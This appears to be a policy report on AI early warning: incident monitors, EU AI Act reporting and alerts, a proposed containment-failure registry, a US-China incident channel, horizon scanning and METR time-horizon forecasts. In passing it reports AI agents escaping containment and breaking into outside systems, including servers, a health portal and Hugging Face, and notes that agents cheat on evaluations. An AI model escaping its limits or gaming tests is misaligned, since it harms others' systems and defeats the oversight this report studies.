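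He was right to be cautious, because Britain got its access back through diplomacy and nothing in the published terms prevents a second block. The institute needs consent from both the developer and the US government, and it cannot appeal if either refuses.

### Incidents in the news

Monitors can also learn from things that have already gone wrong. The OECD calls an event an AI incident if the development or use of an AI system led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. The organisation's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, known as AIM, searches the world's news for both. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure, which in September 2025 ran as follows:

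1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. AIM takes the groups tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority decides. If two of the three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, AIM relabels the event as a hazard.
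4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the country, the kind of harm and its severity. It also compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file, so that AIM does not count the same event twice.

AIM runs every day on events that are one to four days old, so it is much faster than any expert panel. But it cannot record an event until a journalist reports it. When Claude models broke into outside systems in April, there was no news coverage, so AIM could not have recorded the intrusions until Anthropic disclosed them in the summer, about three months later. Processing by AIM would have added at most four days to that delay.

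Press-based collections share this weakness. According to its own guidance, the AI Incident Database, an older catalogue compiled from news reports and research, represents "public incidents" and not everything known inside the industry. The OECD accepts that AIM probably captures only a subset of cases, and does not check the underlying news reports.

AIM's figures are also hard to use as a baseline. The OECD's description gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The method changed in November 2024, and the OECD was still relabelling older cases a year later, so an apparent rise after that date could come from the change in method. Journalists' interests also shift. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted AIM's reports into 14 themes and found that some take up a growing share of coverage, some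 come and go, and others shrink. The paper therefore measures attention at least as much as harm. A fall in stories about privacy might reflect fewer violations or less interest among editors.

All the language models the OECD named in its procedure came from OpenAI, even though AIM has to classify OpenAI's own incidents. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, but the OECD could check by running a sample of articles through another company's model.

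To fill some of the gaps, the OECD planned to accept outside submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. It has also developed a common format for incident reports, described in its *AI Incidents*, so that authorities in different countries can compare cases. The format makes reports easier to combine but does not oblige anyone to submit them.

### Reports from developers

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for it. Participating companies answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, test their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers describe procedures, so they can show that a company has a team for dealing with security breaches without showing whether a breach has occurred.

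European law goes further. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as models "with systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
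- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to make a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the deadlines do not limit how long a company takes to notice.

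A definition that depends on harm also leaves out many useful warnings. An agent that escapes from a test and copies files from a stranger's server may not have caused serious harm to property, but the escape is what matters most to a monitor, because the next agent may reach a hospital. In November 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn for details of every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The wording suggests that routine incident reports had not given the Commission a complete list.

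### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Several hundred scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a different threshold in an open letter on 13 October. They wanted an international body to record failures of containment, cases where an AI model gets past the barriers around it. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations.

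The first recommendation, for immediate use, is that organisations that develop or test models capable of hacking should disconnect them from the internet by default. The second is that governments and experts should establish a body to set standards for safely giving such models more access, and to track failures. The third is that security incidents involving a containment failure "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

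News agencies reported different numbers of signatories on the same day. AFP counted about 225 from 21 countries, in a report carried by Boursorama (2026), while Reuters counted around 400 from 34 countries, in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter's published list had 406 names the next day, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom. The list was evidently still growing, and AFP probably worked from an early version.

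Not everyone thought a new body was needed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of an existential risk.

Even if LeCun is right about the cause, that is not an argument against a registry. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the signatories themselves called the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Engineers can correct such lapses if they hear about them. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the proposal to air accident investigations, from which the whole aviation industry learns. He also said that countries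 could share reports without adopting the same regulations, according to Arab48.

Virkkunen's argument is much stronger for incidents in Europe, where the Commission can already demand information, than for incidents elsewhere. For example, an agent tested in California could break into a computer in Australia, and European authorities might have no right to an explanation.

The letter gives the proposed body no legal authority. Governments would have to require companies to report failures, decide how serious a failure must be before companies report it, and agree how long to keep the details secret. A long delay before publication would protect victims who had not yet repaired their systems, but it would keep other developers from learning about the mistake. The body could mostly avoid this problem by telling developers and affected organisations first and the public later.

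### Qualified alerts in the European Union

Most monitors can choose whether to warn anyone, but the EU has written a warning procedure into its AI Act. In June 2026, the Commission appointed the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts separate from the UN panel. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert about a general-purpose model if it has reason to suspect that the model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, which would bring its developer under stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

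An alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact at the developer. The panel may include information it gathered on its own initiative, so it does not have to wait for a company disclosure or a journal article. The Commission then informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may use its powers to investigate.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious and substantiated systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

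But Article 90 says that the Commission "may" act and sets no deadline, so even a well-founded alert could go unanswered for a long time. The legal test also requires a concrete risk. Panel members could describe a model that helps people attack power grids in those terms much more easily than a gradual loss of entry-level jobs to which dozens of models contribute.

No qualified alert has become public. The panel may have issued one privately, since Article 90 does not require publication, but the European Commission mentioned none when it described the panel's work in late November. After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel helped to investigate past incidents by contributing questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, about five months after its appointment, members were still defining the scope of their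 first work on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on 25 September 2026 to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. It also left open which incidents would justify a message and what the message would contain.

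A channel of this kind could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might suspect the US military. An early message from Washington could give them another explanation while they were still deciding how to respond. They might not believe it, though, because a government that had launched an attack might send the same message.

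Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about which incidents would trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The channel might be used every month under Triolo's threshold but go unused for years under Chan's. Frequent use would at least show officials on both sides that the channel worked.

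Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, since neither government can share information it hasn't received. The United States may have begun to build one. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

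A government with good information may still hesitate to send it, because a notice that an agent has escaped also tells rivals something useful about what the agent can do. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

In mid-November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in New York on 10 November that the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as "proposed".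 Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. The arrangement doesn't include other countries, so it would not have alerted the Australian government when, for instance, an OpenAI agent broke into one of its health portals.

### Early access and the power to act

The table compares these arrangements as they stood in the autumn of 2026.

| Arrangement | What the body sees | How soon | Whom it tells | What it can compel |
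|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by the network of institutes | Unnamed models performing shared test tasks | After each exercise | Other evaluators and the public | Nothing |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | New models, if the developer agrees and Washington does not object | Often before release | Developers and the British government, with some results made public | Nothing |
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | One to four days after the news breaks | Anyone who consults it | Nothing |
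| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies' descriptions of their own procedures | When a company chooses to report | The public | Nothing |
| EU serious-incident reports | Serious harm involving the most capable models | Two to fifteen days after the developer learns of it, under the code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Reports, backed by fines |
| Registry proposed in the October letter | Failures of containment | Undecided | Undecided at first, later the public | Reports, if governments make them compulsory |
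| EU qualified alert | Whatever the panel learns, and information that the Commission obtains for it | No fixed time | The AI Office | The panel nothing; the Commission documents, access to a model or its withdrawal |
| US-China channel | Whatever each government knows and decides to share | Promptly, if it works as intended | The other government | Nothing announced |

The Commission can take a model off the market but depends on others to notice the danger. The British institute may see a dangerous capability before release, though it cannot delay the release. Since the EU panel may use information that it gathers itself, it could base a qualified alert on a British test result. For that to happen in time, Britain's agreements with developers would have to let the institute share unpublished results, and the US government would have to tolerate the sharing.

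## Horizon scanning

Horizon scanners look for changes that nobody is measuring yet and list things to study or prepare for. Incident monitors, by contrast, count harm that has already happened, and evaluators test existing models.

### From weak signals to public scans

Horizon scanning began in business planning. By the 1970s many large companies had elaborate planning systems, including most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis, as Ansoff (1975) observed in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*. Planners needed precise information, and by the time they had it, they had little time left to respond. Ansoff proposed matching the response to the quality of the information. A manufacturer that hears vague talk of an oil embargo can't justify building a new factory, but it can find out how much of its fuel comes from one region. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff,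 1980) described a system for dealing with signals as they arrive, without waiting for the next planning round.

Public agencies later took up the method in health, food safety and conservation. A group of conservation scientists has published a scan every year since 2009. One edition, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, defines the task as a systematic search for medium- to long-term threats and opportunities that a field does not yet recognise well. It gives the introduction of biofuels in North America and Europe as an example of a change that people should have seen sooner.

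A horizon scanner, unlike a forecaster, asks which outcomes to consider and usually gives no dates. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of work on invasive species, explains that scanners look for changes in trade, law or climate that would alter which species can arrive, rather than trying to name the next arrival. The review criticizes researchers for often using the term "horizon scanning" for near-term monitoring or surveys of hot topics.

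### How a scan works

The organisers of a horizon scan first decide its subject, the period it will cover and who will receive the results. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, regard these decisions as a matter of human judgement because they involve choosing between values. For example, a finance ministry and a health ministry would want different signals from the same week's news. *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*, which deals with scanning at the European Food Safety Authority, recommends covering several time horizons at once.

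The participants then collect signals. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, 27 people each submitted two to five issues after consulting their colleagues. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 experts also searched social media, podcasts, government reports and recent papers.

Much of what horizon scanners collect will be worthless. Miles and colleagues distinguish a weak signal from noise, which is random variation or a fault in the data, and from a blip, which is a real change that soon passes. A striking anomaly often makes people suspect the data and look for a second source, which may also be ambiguous.

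Before participants score the issues, the organisers have to make them comparable in breadth, because a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many smaller ones and tends to outscore a specific one. *A Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues for Global Conservation in 2019* (2019) scored each issue on novelty, likelihood and potential impact. The novelty score keeps familiar problems off the list, however serious they are.

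Most scans use some version of the Delphi method. Participants score the issues privately, see the group's scores and reasons without names attached, discuss them and score again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior member to disagree with a famous one, and the second round lets one person's specialist knowledge change other people's minds.

The group may then build scenarios, which describe possible futures in which the main uncertainties turn out differently. Officials can test a policy against each scenario. Finally, the organisers give the results to someone who can act on them.

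In an invented example of these steps, several central banks ask 20 experts to look for ways AI could unsettle finance over the next ten years. One expert, a payments engineer, reads a forum post by a hobbyist whose AI agent moves his savings every night to whichever bank pays the most interest. She learns that two start-ups plan to sell such agents, and submits the issue "AI agents may make bank deposits less stable". The organisers keep it separate from a vaguer entry on AI in banking.

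In the first round, the issue gets median scores of 8 out of 10 for novelty, 7 for impact and 3 for plausibility. AI-written scam emails get 9 for plausibility but only 2 for novelty, and they drop out because banks already track them. Participants who doubt that the first issue is plausible assume that banks will block automatic transfers. The engineer explains that some countries require banks to accept instructions from software the customer has authorised, and in the second round the plausibility score rises to 6.

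The group describes two scenarios. In one, few savers use AI agents and deposits hardly move. In the other, a third of savers use agents built on the same model, and a false rumour about one bank leads the agents to withdraw its deposits within an hour. The group does not say which scenario is more likely. It recommends two steps that would cost little in either case. Banks should count the withdrawals made by software, and the next stress test should include a one-hour bank run. If software withdrawals rise, the central banks could then track the increase from the banks' counts rather than rely on a forum post.

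### Scans of AI by international bodies

The OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023. That August it began surveying the group's members about 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and had identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, the OECD (2024) reported after the group's fifth meeting. The group then cut each list to ten items.

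The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, lists ten priority risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that damage democracy, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and worse inequality. Its policy priorities include clearer liability rules and "red lines" for AI. Few of these would have surprised anyone who followed AI at the time. The group had ranked the items by importance, while the conservation scientists' standard rewards novelty, so by that standard the result was closer to a list of priorities than to a horizon scan.

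At the June 2024 meeting, some members wanted to study what governments should do if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks) arrived by 2027. Others thought the subject already got too much attention. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically but old faults, such as making up facts, remain. Some members also asked for work on AI agents, two years before agents broke into Hugging Face.

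The group's scenarios were a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance, according to the OECD (2025). The scenarios therefore reached senior officials, but to inform a discussion rather than a particular decision.

A second OECD exercise examined how capable AI might become. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) combined horizon scanning with interviews, a study of what drives AI progress, and extrapolation of past trends. It described four scenarios and compared each with an earlier technology. The third column gives the length, in human working time, of software tasks that an AI system would complete at least half the time.

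| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Software task | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About as capable as in 2025 | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
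| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to people in most or all mental abilities | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, which fell ever faster |

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of them. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios but had little confidence in their predictions.

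The analysis used information up to October 2025, and part of it was soon out of date. In May 2026, METR, the research organisation whose measurements the scenarios used, estimated an Anthropic model's time horizon at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is at least four times the length that the first scenario gives for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes. A government that plans with these scenarios therefore needs to have them revised at least once a year.

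The International AI Safety Report used the scenarios in its 2026 edition, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Agreement between the safety report and the OECD paper is weak confirmation, as with the safety report and the UN panel, because Bengio was one of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed and the report's writers also contributed to the OECD paper.

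The OECD scenarios describe what AI will be able to do but mostly leave out its effects on society. Britain's Government Office for Science went further in July 2026 with five scenarios for testing policy, as Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines three rates of progress with other uncertainties, including job losses, misuse and cooperation between states. This makes it more useful than the OECD scenarios for anticipating instability, because the same AI system could cause a crisis under some of these conditions and little trouble under others.

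The European Commission's Joint Research Centre scans mainly for promising technology. Its analysts use software to find terms that have suddenly become more common in scientific papers, and the centre has prepared reports on emerging technologies for the European Innovation Council, which funds inventions. Analysts looking for inventions to fund have less reason to record signs of danger.

In the United Nations system, AI also appears in scans of other subjects. The UN Environment Programme's conservation monitoring centre took part in the conservation scan for 2026, which listed new AI tools among its 15 issues, according to BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. That scan is for people who work on biodiversity, so UN officials responsible for security or employment would have little reason to read it.

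### How often scanners have been right

AI scans are too recent for a ten-year review, so the evidence comes from other fields. *Ten Years On* reviewed the first conservation scan, from 2009. Five of the scan's 15 topics had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Eleven out of 15 is a good result for topics that the scanners chose because few people knew about them. However, the reviewers relied on scientific papers and news coverage, and a topic can attract a lot of both without having much effect.

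Health agencies scan for new drugs and devices, and their record looks weaker. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) treated the predictions of Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre like the results of a medical test. The centre flagged 71 per cent of the technologies that turned out to matter and correctly dismissed 73 per cent of those that did not. But only 14 per cent of the technologies it flagged turned out to matter.

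Those figures imply that about 6 in every 100 technologies were important. The centre would have flagged 4 of the 6, along with about 25 others. That rate is tolerable if each flag leads to a short report, but not if it leads to an expensive programme. When the centre dismissed a technology, it was right 98 per cent of the time, but it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if it had dismissed everything.

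The 71 per cent is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 36 to 92 per cent, probably because so few of the technologies mattered. Health services use these predictions to control how new technologies spread, so prevention may distort the figures too.

*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 health technologies that Spanish scanners had identified between 2016 and 2023. It measured how many later received a full official assessment, which is easier to measure than accuracy. In a preliminary analysis, 31 per cent did, and the scanners had identified each of them three years before its assessment. That lead time is useful, although an agency may have assessed some technologies because the scanners had drawn attention to them.

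*PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 technologies that Singapore's horizon scanners had evaluated in depth with a Canadian agency's list of top trends, and found that 14 belonged to fields on the list. The overlap shows that the two agencies were interested in similar things, but both could have overlooked the same development.

None of these studies counts the important changes that scanners missed. *Ten Years On* started from the 15 topics on the list, so it could not identify important topics the list had left out. To count misses, reviewers would need a separate list of important changes, drawn up by people who had not seen the scan. For AI, a new panel could name the ten most disruptive developments between 2024 and 2030, and reviewers could then check how many were among the OECD group's 38 risks.

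Poor record-keeping makes such checks harder. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners find, select and rank items. If the OECD did not record why it dropped 28 of the 38 risks, a later reviewer could not tell whether it had judged badly or lacked evidence.

### Objections to the method

Critics can object that weak signals look clear only in hindsight, as Wohlstetter said of the signals before Pearl Harbor, and Miles and colleagues partly concede this. After a crisis, anyone who searches old forum posts will find one that seems to have predicted it. Publishing a dated list of signals limits this kind of selective searching, but a long list will include some successes by luck, so reviewers have to grade every item.

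Long lists are also hard for readers to use. Singapore's scanners identified 1,703 technologies in four years and evaluated only 20 of them in depth. Strict ranking shortens the list but tends to remove the strangest items, which have the least evidence behind them. One member of the OECD group wanted to prioritise the risks with the most empirical support, which is sensible for setting policy but would defeat much of the purpose of a scan. Scanners could instead keep the rejected items and score them again each year.

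Shared blind spots are harder to correct. People who receive a good signal may still dismiss it. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, studied how companies screen out information that does not fit their expectations. *Weak signals as a flexible framing space for enhanced management and decision-making* adds that the organisation paying for a scan has its own biases. Delphi rounds do not help when all the participants have the same gap in their knowledge, because their scores will agree.

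Defenders reply that organisers can choose a varied panel. The pollinator scan's organisers balanced their panel by specialism, gender, career stage and region, and recruited from campaign groups and industry as well as universities. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people from institutions in Europe, Asia and the Americas, though all were experts in computer science or robotics. That was reasonable for a study of what AI will be able to do, but the same panel would be a poor choice for predicting how depositors or voters will react.

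The main objection for early warning is that nobody can score a scan for accuracy. A set of scenarios that runs from stagnation to superintelligence can hardly turn out wrong. The usual reply is that scanners aim at preparedness, as Ansoff did. *Preparation not prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, says he stressed an organisation's readiness to detect and respond to change. That reply is fair only if somebody prepares, which reviewers can check by asking whether a ministry changed a budget, a plan or an exercise because of the scan.

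Few studies have tried to evaluate horizon scanning. *Ten Years On* found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of, and more involved in, most of the topics from the 2009 scan, though this might have happened without it. *Effective early warning systems for new and emerging health technologies* (Murphy, Packer and colleagues, 2007) assessed health scanning systems against a list of desirable characteristics. The 13 members of an international network of scanning agencies had graded those characteristics, so the agencies helped set the criteria for judging their own systems.

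### Using AI to scan

AI tools help most with the volume of reading. In 2018 a team at what is now the UK Health Security Agency spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease, according to Miles and colleagues. The agency has since used language models to remove duplicates and extract the disease, place and date from news stories in more than 100 languages. Wider coverage matters because official sources can be late. The earliest reports of COVID-19, for example, came from individual doctors in Wuhan.

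The UN Development Programme's *From Early Warning to Early Action in Egypt* (2025) describes a horizon scanner that the agency's Egypt office built after sudden policy changes and inflation had delayed its projects. The team adapted a system from Sudan, whose sources included radio and song lyrics, to rely more on social media and national statistics. A mathematical model flags economic figures outside their historical range, and an AI system uses these and other data to pick an "emerging issue of the month".

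The office says the tool saves a lot of research time, especially on subjects new to its staff, but gives no accuracy figures. The first full test concerned the arrival of Sudanese migrants, which had already begun, so it assessed how well the tool could help design a response but not whether it could give early warning. Some employees feared that the tool would replace them, and its developers had to explain that its output was only a starting point.

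In April 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot what types of weak signal might precede an outbreak. It listed eight, such as school absences and sales of antiviral drugs. Health agencies have watched indicators like these for years. When the researchers asked about signals that a disease would spread beyond its first outbreak, the chatbot gave nearly the same answer. It was more useful on an ambiguous case, a rise in internet searches for conjunctivitis, where it began with harmless explanations. The researchers warn that chatbots also invent facts, so people have to check their output.

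In another trial, the team asked a chatbot how 100 imaginary experts would vote on the likely cause of the next pandemic, and compared the answer with a real Delphi panel in Brazil. The real experts overwhelmingly chose a virus, while the chatbot gave far more votes to bacteria. Miles and colleagues suggest that experts could discuss such differences to guard against groupthink. The comparison cannot show which panel was right. A chatbot's answers also come from what people have already written, so it may be unreliable for spotting changes that hardly anyone has noticed.

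## Forecasting AI capabilities

A horizon scan can list a possible development, such as AI agents that move bank deposits, without estimating when it will happen. A government deciding when to repair hospital software or train inspectors needs at least a range of dates. Most attempts to estimate those dates start by forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. Such a forecast does not cover how those systems will affect jobs, banks or elections.

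The most common method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring successive systems on one scale and extending the line through the results. This requires a scale that stays useful for years. Most AI tests don't, because models soon "saturate" them by scoring close to the maximum, and scores on the harder tests that replace them can't be compared with the earlier scores, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

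### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, whose measurements the OECD scenarios used, built the scale many forecasters now rely on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed rating each AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

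METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores them. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human task time. In simplified form,

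chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 25 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon may be more relevant to attacks that a criminal can repeat, and the 80 per cent horizon to job losses, since an employer replacing a bookkeeper would usually not accept failure half the time.

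The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The figure doesn't show that an agent can do two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's human testers had as little background as a new hire, and most of the tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable answer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that these tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR concedes much of the criticism about contrived tasks. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

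These faults affect the level of the horizon more than its trend. If every score is ten times too high, the doubling time stays the same. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and general computer use, often with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels.

### Competing doubling times

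The original paper estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found faster growth in recent years. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from that update. The last column of the table converts each estimate into annual growth.

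| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported in the press | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of starting year, and some comes from the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, compared with 131 days on the newer one. The 89-day figure also predates a March 2026 correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

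The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale, offers a partial check. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. These figures imply that the horizon doubles every 3.7 to 4.3 months. The check is only partial because forecasters derived the rule from METR's data.

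Nobody knows how long this pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent speed partly to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Developers could expand it quickly while it used only a small share of their computing budgets. The post therefore predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. If the press reports of the November update are right, the slowdown had not yet begun.

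### Readings at the top of the range

To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January set had 31 long tasks, but METR had measured how long people took for only five.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper bound is 13 times the lower, which equals 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. An interval that wide could hide either a sharp acceleration or a slowdown. In May, METR added a notice that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

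Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the longer set on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The update also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend for checkable tasks with some confidence, but has much less basis for predicting when AI will choose good research directions.

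### What an annual report misses

A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. Between two yearly reports, task length grows eightfold if it doubles every four months and about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven. If one report gives a task length of 16 hours, the figure a year later would be 128 hours (about three working weeks) at the faster rate and about 53 hours at the slower rate.

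The evidence is also some months old when the report is published. If the writers stop collecting it four months before publication, a reader who consults an annual report just before the next edition relies on information that is 16 months old. By then, task length would have grown 16-fold at the faster rate and almost fivefold at the slower.

The International AI Safety Report could not keep pace with AI progress in its first year, according to three of its writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cites a study in which the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time at least tripled in length between January and August 2025, from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

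A report stays useful for longer if it gives the rate of growth as well as the latest level. An official who reads "16 hours, doubling every four months" can estimate the current level without waiting for the next edition. But that estimate will be wrong if the trend changes, which is when a warning would be most useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking several indicators in real time and looking for breaks in the trend.

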